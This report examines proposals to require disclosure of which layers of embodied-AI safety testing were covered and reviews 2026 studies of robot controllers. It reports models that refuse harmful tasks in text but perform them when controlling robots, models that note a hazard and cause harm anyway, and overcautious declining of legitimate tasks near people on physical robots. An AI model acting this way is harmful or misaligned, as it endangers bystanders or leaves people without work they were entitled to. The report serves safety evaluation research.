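# Mandatory Disclosure of Evaluation Coverage for Embodied AI

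## What is a coverage statement, and who has proposed one?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a warehouse robot, a delivery drone or a self-driving car. A coverage statement is a document that the maker or user of such a system would file to explain what they tested for safety, what they left untested, and why. Failure-First, a small Australian project, proposed the idea in March 2026 and acknowledged that no regulatory framework required one.

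A tester can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice by reading its answers. A robot that runs on a similar model produces an answer, then motor commands, then a movement, and a tester can examine any one of these without the others. A buyer who reads that the robot "passed safety testing" cannot tell which of these the tester examined, and the proposal would require the maker to disclose it.

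Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, admit that the term "embodied AI" is partly a marketing device for setting recent systems apart from traditional robotics. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety research, draw a more useful distinction. They use "robotics" for all physical robots, including a factory arm that repeats one programmed motion, and "embodied AI" for agents that use learned intelligence to perceive, reason and act in a loop. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *Physical AI* (2026), prefers the term "physical AI" and distinguishes it from embodied AI, but the robots this report covers fall under both.

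### From an instruction to a movement

A worker might tell a warehouse robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base and a few cameras, to pick up a red box. The robot runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe control in such a model as a prediction problem. Just as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of a sentence, a VLA predicts the next fragment of a sequence that mixes pictures and words. Software decodes the prediction into joint angles, speeds, forces and a command to open or close the gripper. The motors move, the cameras take a new picture, and the model predicts again, until the box is in the gripper.

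Several firms may be involved with this one robot. One trained the model, and another built the arm. An integrator combined the model and arm into a working installation in the warehouse, and the warehouse company, as the deployer, uses it. Each firm may have done some testing.

If the red box is on a high shelf and a second worker is kneeling under it, carrying out the same innocent instruction could injure somebody.

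The evaluation layer, the level at which a tester observes the system, affects how much of this she notices. Failure-First's *The Evaluation Crisis in Embodied AI Safety* distinguishes three layers. At the text layer, the tester reads what the model says. She might order it to drop the box on the kneeling man and check whether it refuses in words. At the action layer, she judges whether the model's plan or motor commands would hurt someone, even if no machine carries them out. At the physical layer, someone runs the plan or commands in a physics simulation or on a real arm with a dummy under the shelf, and the tester records what happens to the dummy. At every layer, a grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether the robot passed.

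Each layer requires more information than the one before. For the text layer, the grader needs only words. For the action layer, the grader needs the joint angles, speeds and forces, and Failure-First points out that robot makers have no common format for them. For the physical layer, the tester must also know what the box weighs, how slippery the shelf is and where people are standing. Someone must also set a threshold for harm by deciding how hard a knock counts as dangerous.

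Researchers already build tests along these lines. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) presents a framework for testing language models that direct robots. One test measures whether a model refuses dangerous commands, and others measure its planning. A simulator then runs the plans, and some that look reasonable fail because they lack a necessary step. *HazardArena* (2026) tests the physical layer in simulation. Its software scans each run for the first moment when the robot attempts the task, then for when it commits to the task, and then for when it completes it. By default, it detects an attempt using a distance threshold of 10 centimetres. The record therefore distinguishes a robot that reaches for the hazard and fumbles from one that never reaches for it.

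### What the three layers leave out

Feng and colleagues use the word "layer" differently, to mean one of the four parts into which they divide an embodied system. The right-hand column below gives illustrative failures for the warehouse robot.

| System layer | Parts on the warehouse robot | A failure that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Cameras, laser scanner, motors, battery | False laser signals hide an obstacle |
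| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, the software that passes messages between parts | A stop command arrives late |
| Algorithm and decision | The VLA, planning and control software | The model chooses a path over the kneeling worker |
| Cloud, edge and data | Software updates, training data, the link to the rest of the fleet | An update changes the grip of every robot at once |

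An evaluation layer is a place from which a tester watches the machine. The two schemes do not line up, and a coverage statement that mixed them would confuse its readers. If a box falls in a physical-layer test, the fall alone does not show which of the four rows contained the fault. A text-layer tester sees only the output of the third row. A tester who works in simulation has no real motors, and probably no real drivers or update server. So "we tested the physical layer" could describe a week with a real arm in a real aisle, or an afternoon in a simulator that leaves out much of the machine. Feng and colleagues stress that faults can spread between their layers, as when a false positioning signal causes a collision even though the planning software works correctly. A tester who never feeds the robot a false signal will not find that fault at any evaluation layer.

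Breadth is also missing, since a firm could test all three layers with one box, one shelf and no people. A regulator would want to know the evaluation coverage, meaning the share of the relevant layers, hazards and conditions that somebody tested. Hazard classes are the kinds of harm the machine could cause, such as crushing, burning or dropping a load on someone. Operating conditions are the places, tasks, people and environments for which the maker intends the system. Even a truthful report that all of these were tested can mislead. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of two vehicles driving one behind the other. A tester who samples from normal operation may get almost entirely uneventful runs and see too few failures to estimate how likely a collision is.

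Some harms fall outside the scheme altogether. Perlo and colleagues count informational, economic and social risks alongside physical ones. For example, the warehouse robot's cameras film the staff all day, which creates a privacy risk that tests of falling boxes don't measure.

### Four things a law could demand

A law about testing could ask for at least four things, and people who argue about "transparency" for robots tend to run them together.

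A rule for embodied AI could require firms to run tests, and Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification. It could require firms to publish their results, such as how often a warehouse robot dropped a box. It could also require them to report incidents that happen after deployment. F1-STD-001, a draft standard from Failure-First with ten requirements, would give firms 72 hours to report safety incidents, including near misses, to the authorities. Or a rule could require firms to state their coverage, meaning what they tested and what they did not. A coverage statement for the warehouse robot might disclose that its maker tested verbal refusals, and tested lifting in simulation, but never tested the real arm with a person under the shelf.

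Only the fourth demand is a coverage statement. It is weaker than the others in one respect, because a firm that tested nothing could comply by admitting it. But a firm can meet the other three demands by running every compulsory test, publishing a pass rate of 95 per cent and reporting each accident on time, and outsiders may still not know what the 95 per cent was a percentage of. A coverage statement also differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A coverage statement only lists what the firm did and did not test.

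### How the proposal arose

The proposal grew out of a complaint about automatic graders. In its *Evaluator Calibration Disclosure Standard* of early March 2026, the Failure-First project asked anyone who publishes a safety benchmark scored by an automatic grader to disclose five things: which model did the grading, who made it, its known weaknesses, any conflict of interest, and whether its version stays fixed. The project then made the same disclosures about its own grading. It had used one small model to grade 10,944 results before a human check of 20 of them found that the model was right 15 per cent of the time.

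About a week later, Failure-First widened its focus from the grader to the whole evaluation. Its Report 93 added a "coverage statement" to the card, on which the evaluator would name the layer it works at and tick the kinds of attack it cannot detect. Report 96 demanded that this be compulsory: "An evaluation that covers only text-layer testing must say so." The report makes four demands in all: compulsory testing by independent laboratories, public summaries for the riskier systems, incident reports and coverage statements. For warehouse robots that work behind barriers, however, it would accept text-layer testing alone if the evaluator disclosed what that leaves out, so the coverage statement would replace the other tests.

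This original version is narrower than the coverage statement defined at the start. It describes an evaluator's method rather than a product. Its tick-boxes list types of attack, so they leave out accidents, such as a warehouse robot dropping a box on someone.

The reasoning behind it rests on what Failure-First calls the problem of false assurance. The problem arises when an evaluator knows, or should know, that its method cannot detect the most dangerous class of failures, but publishes a good result without saying so. Buyers, regulators and deployers then believe the system is safer than it is. On this reasoning, the evaluator has misled them, whatever it intended. Report 93 gives the example of a deployer who learns that a robot passed 95 per cent of its safety tests, when that figure covers only failures the evaluator could detect and the tests left out every case in which an ordinary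 instruction becomes dangerous because of the surroundings.

The project therefore assigns duties to four parties. Evaluators should state what their methods miss. Model developers should not present a partial evaluation as a complete one. Regulators should ask about scope before they accept results in a conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a product meets EU safety law. Deployers should ask their evaluators which layer they tested.

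The first step of the argument relies on a stronger claim than it needs. In Report 88, Failure-First proposed an "Inverse Detectability-Danger Law", which holds that text-layer graders are worst at detecting the attacks that would do the most physical harm. The evidence was 91 graded outputs, all from small models, across 13 families of attack that the project ranked by danger on its own judgement. The project fairly called the result hypothesis-generating, but its list of limitations omits that some of the correlation follows from the definitions. The danger scale gives its top score to harm that arises from ordinary instructions in a dangerous setting and its bottom score to harm confined to text. Detectability depends on how often the grader classifies an attack as a harmless request. An attack in ordinary words therefore gets its high danger score for the same feature that leads the grader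 to classify it as harmless. Failure-First's later *IDDL DLA Counter-Example Analysis* also describes an exception, a family of attacks that rates high on danger but scored as fully detectable in all seven graded cases.

The argument about false assurance still holds, because it requires only that a tester who reads just the text does not see the movement, and that some movements are dangerous. Feng and colleagues also argue that checks on text do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the machine and its surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a hazardous act. The least supported step is the claim about readers. Report 93 describes an imagined deployer who takes 95 per cent at face value, but gives no evidence about real deployers. An integrator with its own safety engineers might well know what a text-layer benchmark leaves out, in which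 case the missing caveat would not mislead them.

### What kind of source Failure-First is

Failure-First has one human member, Adrian Wedd, of Cygnet in Tasmania. The rest of its listed team are sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each with a standing brief and named after a companion in the television series *Doctor Who*. Wedd says openly that the agent sessions produce the reports, and that he sets the direction, reviews the findings and takes responsibility for what appears. "Clara Oswald", who signs Report 88 as Principal Research Analyst, is one of these sessions, so by Wedd's account a language model drafted the coverage statement under his supervision. His background is in cybersecurity for Tasmania's public housing agency and, before that, in technology for environmental campaigns. Failure-First traces its method to his years planning protests for Greenpeace, where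 he learned to list what could go wrong before acting.

The project also sells the kind of assessment it recommends. Failure-First's *Introducing Structured Safety Assessments for Embodied AI* lists a quick scan at 5,000 to 10,000 Australian dollars and a full assessment at 25,000 to 50,000. The full assessment produces a report meant for a maker's conformity assessment. The report could be added to the technical documentation, the file of designs, risk assessments and test reports that EU law requires a maker to keep. A rule that made firms account for untested layers would bring such a business customers. The project says that it does not certify systems as safe or replace conformity assessment bodies. The independent ones, called notified bodies, need official authorisation to carry out EU conformity assessments.

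No institution has taken up the work either. Failure-First states that no standards body has adopted F1-STD-001 or Failure-First's *Draft Standards Language*, a shorter text on how robots should fail and hand over control. Failure-First lists papers beside the names of well-known conferences, but these look like places it hopes to publish. The paper listed for NeurIPS 2026, Wedd (2026), in *Failure-First*, is labeled "Draft".

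Failure-First's figures need to be read with care. It acknowledges in Report 100 that, apart from one experiment with a small wheeled robot, all its evaluation is "text-in, text-out", and that it has not checked its grader against human judgement at scale. Its case that robots need testing beyond the text layer therefore rests almost entirely on its own text-layer tests, a limitation it discloses, as it asks others to do. Report 100 is also inconsistent. It gives the rate at which VLAs refuse outright as zero in one place, based on 63 graded outputs, and as 11 per cent in another, based on 173. The 11 per cent figure appears under a heading that says such models never refuse. The argument about false assurance does not depend on any of these figures, but they are not the best first source on how often robots pass at one layer and fail at another.

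### Neighbouring proposals

The academic surveys support the premise, but they call for more and better testing rather than a coverage statement. Feng and colleagues want interactive benchmarks that follow a risk across all four of their system layers, with the robot reacting to a changing scene. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical AI* has a chapter on evaluation, safety and governance, which includes layered tests of capability and failures that cascade from one layer to the next. Even if researchers built all of these tests, a maker could run a third of them and advertise the result. The forum post *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* argues that there is a gap opposite to the one Failure-First describes: robot makers have solved the problem of robots bumping into people but have left the model's decisions unguarded. Both complaints can be true, because AI testers read the model's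 text and safety engineers measure physical contact, and the choice of movement in between may get little attention from either.

The proposals closest to a coverage statement concern AI evaluation in general. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, advises evaluators to state the intended context of use, the configuration they tested, and the uncertainty and limitations of the result, and to withhold details that could enable misuse. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* go further by showing the scores a developer has published alongside an empty cell for each score it has not, on the principle that "Gaps are data." However, the Canadian guidance is advice to evaluators, and EvalEval fills its cards from scores that developers or outside evaluators have already reported.

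## Can a robot pass at one layer and fail at another?

It can, and for some models the gap is total. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol always refused to give written help with five dangerous tasks, but never refused when it was controlling a real two-armed robot and was told to do them. Other models show smaller gaps, and some apparent safety at the physical layer is actually clumsiness.

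### How the layers come apart

Robot software acts on only part of what a model produces. Failure-First describes a model that is ordered to drive through a pedestrian area without stopping. The model writes a warning about pedestrians and then supplies the route. A person would read the warning, but the software that turns the output into movement uses only the coordinates.

Many VLAs produce no words. The developers of π0 and OpenVLA, two VLAs that appear in several of the studies below, started from models that handle language and trained them further to output only movements, using examples that contained no refusals. *HazardArena* suggests that this extra training may suppress or bypass what the original model knew about danger. The evidence is indirect. A general-purpose model used as a safety monitor in the study flagged every electrical, fire and privacy hazard, so such models do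 have this kind of knowledge before anyone trains them to move a robot arm.

A robot's surroundings can also make a harmless instruction dangerous. A tester who reads only the text of "Close the microwave" would find nothing wrong with it. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this instruction with a cat in the path of the door. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned to avoid the cat but still hit it.

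Danger can also build up over several steps. In one test in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the robot to move a pan onto a wooden board and then to put the pan in her hands. Each request is ordinary, but the pan has been on the heat. In another test, the user mentioned a pear allergy, and in the next round Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate. Zhu and colleagues saw only two such memory lapses outside the two weakest models. Deliberate attacks seem to succeed much more often. Failure-First cites a 2026 study, Blindfold, in which individually harmless instructions added up to harmful actions in 93.2 per cent of 187 tests.

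Sometimes a robot makes a sound decision but carries it out badly. In Zhu and colleagues' physical trials, GPT-6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.7 both struck the tabletop, and Grok also hit the camera on the robot's wrist. Testing only the models' text output would not have revealed these collisions.

### Four studies of current models

Most of the good evidence dates from 2026 and comes from *HazardArena* and the three studies just named. Some of the robots in these studies run on VLAs, and others run on general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, that receive camera images and issue movement commands through tools.

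| Study | Controllers | Trials | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 7 general-purpose models | 175 in simulation for each type of robot control; 864 on a real robot | A language model in simulation; labels from transcripts and video on the robot |
| Chang and colleagues | 12 general-purpose models, 8 VLAs | 273 hazardous runs per general-purpose model, all simulated | The simulator's record of where things ended up; a language model for the reasons behind refusals |
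| Zhu and colleagues | 6 general-purpose models | 276 simulated runs or 13 real ones per model, and both for three models | People |
| *HazardArena* | 4 VLAs | 10 pairs of simulated tasks; 100 real trials per instruction for one VLA | The simulator's record, for the simulated tasks |

### The same model in chat and in control

Sun and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the layer, because they gave the same models the same tasks and changed only the interface. The seven models refused 73 per cent of requests when a user named the objects and asked for step-by-step instructions. They refused 84 per cent when a written prompt said that the model controlled a robot and asked for its plan. When the models could see camera images and move the gripper of a simulated robot, they refused only 19 per cent.

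Refusals stayed at 18 per cent when the researchers gave the robot controllers the same list of objects they had used in the text test, which suggests that the models were not simply failing to recognise what was on the table. When asked in text for a plan to put a can of compressed air on a burner, the models refused in 51 of 70 samples, but they never refused this task when controlling the robot with the same list.

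The transcripts from the real robot show different faults. GPT-6 Sol never recognised a baby doll as a doll, or even as human-shaped. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bottles of bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, but still tried to pour them into one cup in 18 of those 21. In the 174 real runs where a model went along with the burner task, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, though the same models mention these hazards when asked in text.

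There are only five tasks, each with a single wording, and the headline figure counts refusals rather than injuries. One task, stabbing the doll, is also an odd test of safety because, as Sun and colleagues concede, it is not in itself violent. It did produce a gap in the other direction, though, since the robot controllers refused it in 18 of 35 simulated trials, while the two Claude models had agreed to every written request for it from a user. A text-layer score can therefore make a robot look either less safe or safer than it is.

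### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

Chang and colleagues tested each general-purpose model in two ways on the same scene. In one test, the model was given a picture of the scene and an instruction, and answered yes or no to whether following the instruction would be risky. In the other, it controlled a simulated arm. They built 91 hazardous household scenes, in which the only safe course was to decline, and 12 similar scenes without hazards.

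Ten of the twelve models classified more than 87 per cent of the hazardous instructions as risky. Only two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, refused in more than 70 per cent of runs when controlling the arm. GPT-6 Luna classified 95.6 per cent of the instructions as risky but caused harm in 63.4 per cent of runs. Across all twelve models, 37.4 per cent of hazardous runs ended in harm.

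A model's yes-or-no score for spotting danger does not predict how much damage it does. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two published figures is about −0.04, which is effectively zero. Excluding three models that failed most of the tasks brings it to −0.2. A negative correlation would suggest that models better at spotting danger do less damage, but one this weak means little with nine models.

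Runs ended in harm 25.2 per cent of the time when the instruction's wording alone revealed the harm, as in an order to put a knife on a baby, and 49.7 per cent of the time when only the picture revealed it. Poisoning scenes had the highest rate, at 61.1 per cent. They involved actions such as leaving a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, which is easy for a robot to do and doesn't look like an injury.

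In about half of the harmful runs, the model's notes neither mentioned the victim nor described the hazard as dangerous. This suggests that the models often fail to use knowledge they have while carrying out a task. Adding a line to the prompt stating that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent.

The simulator cannot represent fire, heat or breakage, so "harm" here means that the robot created a dangerous arrangement of objects, such as a tissue box on a lit burner. Three people who watched 100 of the runs agreed with the automatic verdict on 98 of them.

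### When clumsiness passes for caution

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the worst score of the twelve models at recognising hazards, 48 per cent, but the second-lowest rate of harm, 7.3 per cent. It caused little harm because it failed at 92.3 per cent of the hazardous tasks. Physical tests can therefore also be misleading. A firm could run hundreds of them honestly and injure no one only because its robot was unable to complete the tasks.

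The VLAs in Chang and colleagues' study show the same effect. They almost never declined to move, and most did little harm because they could not do the tasks. The researchers then trained three of them on similar tasks that contained no hazards, and these three got better at both the harmless tasks and the harmful ones. For π0.5, a newer relative of π0, harm rose from 19.0 to 34.6 per cent.

*HazardArena* deals with this problem by pairing each unsafe task with safe ones that need the same movements. Handing a baby a knife, for example, takes the same skill as handing it a toy. On a real arm, with a soft mannequin as the baby, π0 completed 89 per cent of the safe handovers and 82 per cent of the unsafe ones. Across five groups of tasks, the averages were 46.0 per cent for safe tasks and 39.6 per cent for unsafe ones. So the robot's failures on the unsafe tasks mostly reflect its general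 failure rate, and very little of the difference between safe and unsafe tasks looks like judgement.

Counting only completed harm can rank two robots in the wrong order. In a simulated task involving an electrical outlet, a vision-language-action model called NORA completed the hazardous act in 34 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for a rival. A tester who recorded only completed acts would therefore have rated NORA slightly safer, even though it reached the point just before completion in 62 per cent of runs, compared with the rival's 46 per cent.

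In the same experiments, mixing examples of refusal into π0's training reduced hazardous completions on the real arm from 39.6 to 0.4 per cent, and performance on the safe tasks held up. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked or sounded nearly alike. VLAs can learn to refuse, but a test that used only obvious hazards would overstate how well they had learned to do so.

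Task success is no substitute for safety testing, because one model can complete far more tasks than another and be barely safer. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) ran each VLA 200 times on each of four sets of simulated tasks. OpenVLA completed 69.4 per cent and scored 77.4 per cent for safety, while π0.5 completed 96.6 per cent and scored 77.6 per cent for safety.

### What the older benchmarks can see

Several well-known robot safety benchmarks work at the text layer, even when they include pictures. Chang and colleagues point out that the first version of ASIMOV, a series from Google DeepMind, built questions from hospital injury reports and graded a written answer. SafeAgentBench carries out the plans in a simulated home, but its instructions state the harm. By Chang and colleagues' figures, models do best when the harm is stated, so a good score on such cases gives little assurance about a hazard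 the instruction doesn't mention, such as a cat behind a microwave door.

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, uses text, images and video, and includes questions about the limits of a particular machine. For instance, if a robot has a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, the test checks whether the model stays within that limit when it points to an object. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), the paper that introduced ASIMOV-2.0, reports that models tended to score lower on actions, images and video than on text. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every major model tested broke such machine limits at least 30 per cent of the time. That percentage is out of date because the models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer ones have since replaced.

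*IS-Bench* (2025) follows a household task from start to finish and checks for risks that arise along the way. The models tested completed fewer than 40 per cent of the tasks safely. *IS-Bench* tests whether a robot carries out an acceptable task safely, whereas Chang and colleagues test whether it refuses an unacceptable one. A robot could do well on one test and badly on the other, even though both run in simulation and would count as "physical layer" on a disclosure form.

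In July, Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, the latest benchmark in its series, which covers the handover between two models inside one robot. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether the reasoning model will refuse an unsafe command from the model that controls movement, and whether it flags impossible tasks or asks a person for help.

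### Failure-First's traces and its "law"

Failure-First's best-known finding is that half of 58 graded model outputs, drawn from seven groups of attacks, paired a verbal caution with the requested action, and none was an outright refusal. The actions were written descriptions that no robot carried out, and most of the models were small. The grader also labeled nearly a third of a set of harmless outputs as compliance with an attack.

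The pattern also appears in current models, though less often. Chang and colleagues sorted 1,224 harmful runs by cause. In 16.3 per cent, the model's notes showed that it had noticed a danger, with remarks such as "keep a safe gap from the flame", but it caused the harm anyway. That is roughly 200 runs, or 6 per cent of all hazardous runs. For Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two models that refused most, such runs account for two thirds of the harm that remained. In one case the model guarded against the wrong danger, taking care not to touch a baby while placing medicine next to it.

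The "Inverse Detectability-Danger Law" is a broader claim, that the most dangerous failures are the hardest to see in text, and it rests on only 91 outputs across 13 groups of attacks. Failure-First acknowledges that all the models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and that a single grader with 1.5 billion parameters judged every output. Four of the 13 groups had the same success rate, 30 per cent, which Failure-First says may partly reflect the limits of such a small grader.

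The danger scores are a bigger problem. They are Failure-First's own judgement, they overlap by definition with detectability, and they are inconsistent within the report. The main table rates one group of attacks "medium" and another "high", but the appendix gives the "medium" group the higher score.

A later Failure-First policy brief reports the law's correlation as a Spearman coefficient of −0.847 across 27 groups of attack. A Spearman coefficient compares two rankings and runs from −1, when one is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when they match, so −0.847 would be a strong inverse relationship. But the brief does not show the calculation or list the 27 groups or their danger scores. The original report declined to compute a coefficient, on the ground that danger was a judgement and not a measurement, and the brief does not explain what changed. It does disclose that some groups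 contained as few as four outputs. In a group of four, one different verdict from the grader changes the detectability score by 25 percentage points. The coefficient should not be treated as evidence for the law until Failure-First publishes the data behind it.

Failure-First also proposed an experiment in which the grader would regrade 20 outputs from the group rated most dangerous, this time with a description of the surroundings along with the text. If the grader then detected the danger, the problem would be a missing input, which is fairly easy to supply, rather than an inherent limit of graders that read text. The report calls this experiment its highest priority and records it as "not attempted".

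Chang and colleagues' results better support a weaker claim, that robots do more harm when an instruction's wording reveals less of the danger. The results concern how models behave, not what graders notice, and they do not show that the hidden harms are worse. The coverage statement needs only the weaker claim.

### When one layer does predict another

Text checks can work well when the instruction names the hazard. *HazardArena* tested a monitor that decides whether to let the robot proceed. Given only the instruction text, it caught 91.6 per cent of the unsafe tasks but also stopped 25 per cent of the safe ones. Given only the picture, it caught 24.2 per cent of the unsafe tasks. *HazardArena*'s instructions name the hazardous object, which gives a text-only monitor most of the information it needs. A firm whose robot accepts only a short menu of commands might reasonably rely on a text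 check.

Simulation predicts real robot behaviour fairly well. In Sun and colleagues' study, six models that controlled the gripper refused 19 per cent of the time in simulation and 18 per cent over 612 trials on the real robot, and each model's two rates were also close. Three models that set the joint angles refused more often on the real robot (41 per cent) than in simulation (31 per cent). The *HazardArena* pattern also held on a real robot arm.

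Studies of ordinary performance report similar agreement. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator's scores for eight robot controllers had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-world results. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations, for four controllers. These simulators are unusually good, however. *PolaRiS* (2025) found that existing simulated benchmarks gave an unreliable signal, and got a much stronger correlation by rebuilding real scenes from short video scans.

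A safety regulator would also need more than a high correlation. If a simulator reported half of every robot's true accident rate, it would still rank the robots perfectly, and the correlation would be 1. It would work well for choosing between two robots but poorly for deciding whether either was safe enough. All three of these studies also measured whether robots finished their tasks, not whether they hurt anyone.

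*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) offers a way to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Testers run the same set-ups in simulation and on the real robot, then measure how much the differences between paired results vary. If they vary widely, the simulated results are a poor guide to the real robot's performance. The usual causes are unrealistic images and unrealistic object motion in the simulation. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, lists contact physics, hardware delays and the unpredictability of people among the things its simulation cannot fully capture. These factors are central to whether a robot working beside people injures someone.

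Direct comparisons of harm, as opposed to refusal or success, are still scarce. Zhu and colleagues recorded harm, including near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, in 11 per cent of simulated runs and 15 per cent of real runs for GPT-6 Astra, and in 18 and 38 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol's 38 per cent represents five of 13 runs, and a batch that size would contain five or more harmful runs about 7 per cent of the time even if the true rate were 18 per cent. The real tests also included a larger share of tasks that require the robot to plan around a hazard, which these models handle badly. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed all five harmful tasks it received on a real arm, with one attempt at each. The paper presents this as evidence that the risk is real, not as an estimate of how often it occurs.

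A model that works near people in simulation may refuse to do so on a physical robot. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated scenes, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined to work near a person. On the physical robot, neither they nor two other leading models managed to move a cleaver safely around a human hand or hand someone a small knife. The models often did not start, and sometimes they lifted the arm and then declined. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Human-Presence Gap". The models were more cautious on the physical robot but useless for the job, and a buyer who had seen only the simulated results would not have expected either.

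## What do robot developers say today about what they tested?

Robot developers publish a lot about how well their robots work but very little about safety. Of the seven developers compared here, only Google DeepMind appears to describe safety tests of its current models, and its model cards do not give the number of trials.

### Seven developers compared

A model card is a short public document in which a developer describes a model, its intended uses and its known limits. Google DeepMind published two for robot models on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) covers a model that watches a scene, plans a task and sends instructions to a VLA. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) covers a VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. NVIDIA has a card for GR00T N1.7, its VLA for humanoid robots.

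The evidence on the other companies is thinner. For 1X, which makes a household humanoid called NEO, it includes Failure-First's directory entry *1X Technologies*, which records "No public safety whitepaper yet". Failure-First last checked the entry on 22 March 2026. For Tesla and Unitree, the evidence comes from Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), a post on the blog of a company that sells AI agents for customer support. Utomo looked for task success rates, not safety tests, so the rows for Tesla and Unitree are the least certain.

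"Not reported" in the table means only that the developer did not report the test; it may well have run it. DeepMind does not sort its tests by layer, so assigning them to layers requires interpretation.

| Developer, model, date | Text layer | Action layer | Physical layer | Trials | Tester | Named as untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini Robotics ER 2, July 2026 | Harmful content, safety instructions, noticing people | Refusing unsafe commands, asking for help | A humanoid stopping for a person | Not reported in the card | Google DeepMind | Not reported |
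| Google DeepMind, On-Device 2, July 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Collisions, quality of motion, unfamiliar conditions | Not reported | Google DeepMind | Mobile robots, whole-body control |
| NVIDIA, GR00T N1.7, undated | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Safety in each buyer's own use |
| Physical Intelligence, π0.6 and π0.7, February to April 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
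| Figure, Figure 03, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1X, NEO, March 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Tesla, Optimus, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Unitree, UnifoLM-VLA-0, August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

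NVIDIA leaves much of the testing to its customers. In the GR00T model card, it advises anyone who builds the model into a larger system to do additional testing with data from their own use. However, NVIDIA says in its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that it stores all relevant data from its risk evaluations in its model cards. A buyer might therefore treat a missing result on an NVIDIA card as stronger evidence that the test wasn't run than a similar omission by another company.

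Physical Intelligence, which developed π0 and π0.5, publishes many figures, but they measure performance. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (2026) describes its work with partner companies. Its model ran a laundry robot autonomously 92 per cent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). A robot can hit a worker with its arm while running autonomously, and the *SafeVLA-Bench* results give a buyer no reason to infer safety from a high success rate.

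The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that Physical Intelligence admitted it could hardly determine which of π0.7's test tasks were truly new to the model, because the training data was so large and varied. A developer trying to test a model on unfamiliar tasks may therefore unknowingly test it on tasks it was trained on.

Figure promised more than this in early 2025, when it was setting up a safety centre for its humanoids. heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* describes plans to test whether the robots stay stable, recognise people and animals, and move out of the way. Figure also promised quarterly safety reports that would list failures.

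That November, the company's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it, claiming that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* reports his further claim that a product safety plan helped to secure investment and that Figure "gutted" it in the same month that the funding round closed. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are true, investors relied on a safety plan that the company then cut back.

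In August 2026, Figure's chief executive released a video of a Figure 03 robot climbing a short ladder. TechRepublic's *Figure 03 Humanoid Robot Climbs Ladder Autonomously in New Demo* (2026) pointed out that Figure had not published success data for the climb. Viewers therefore cannot tell whether the robot fell off on earlier attempts.

The lack of published tests matters most for 1X, because its customers are households. The company planned to deliver NEO to its first private customers in the United States by the end of 2026, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*. The robot weighs about 30 kilograms and can carry about 25. At NEO's launch, according to The Robot Report, 1X discussed safety in terms of hardware design, which does not show how the robot performed in tests.

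### What a buyer could learn from Google DeepMind

Suppose an integrator wants to use DeepMind's models to run the warehouse robot, which has one arm on a wheeled base. Google DeepMind says in the On-Device 2 card that it evaluated the model primarily on standing two-armed robots, and that the risks of mobile platforms and whole-body control are therefore outside the model's current scope. The integrator now knows that DeepMind's safety tests do not cover a machine like its own. This disclosure is close to a coverage statement, and DeepMind made it without a law requiring coverage statements.

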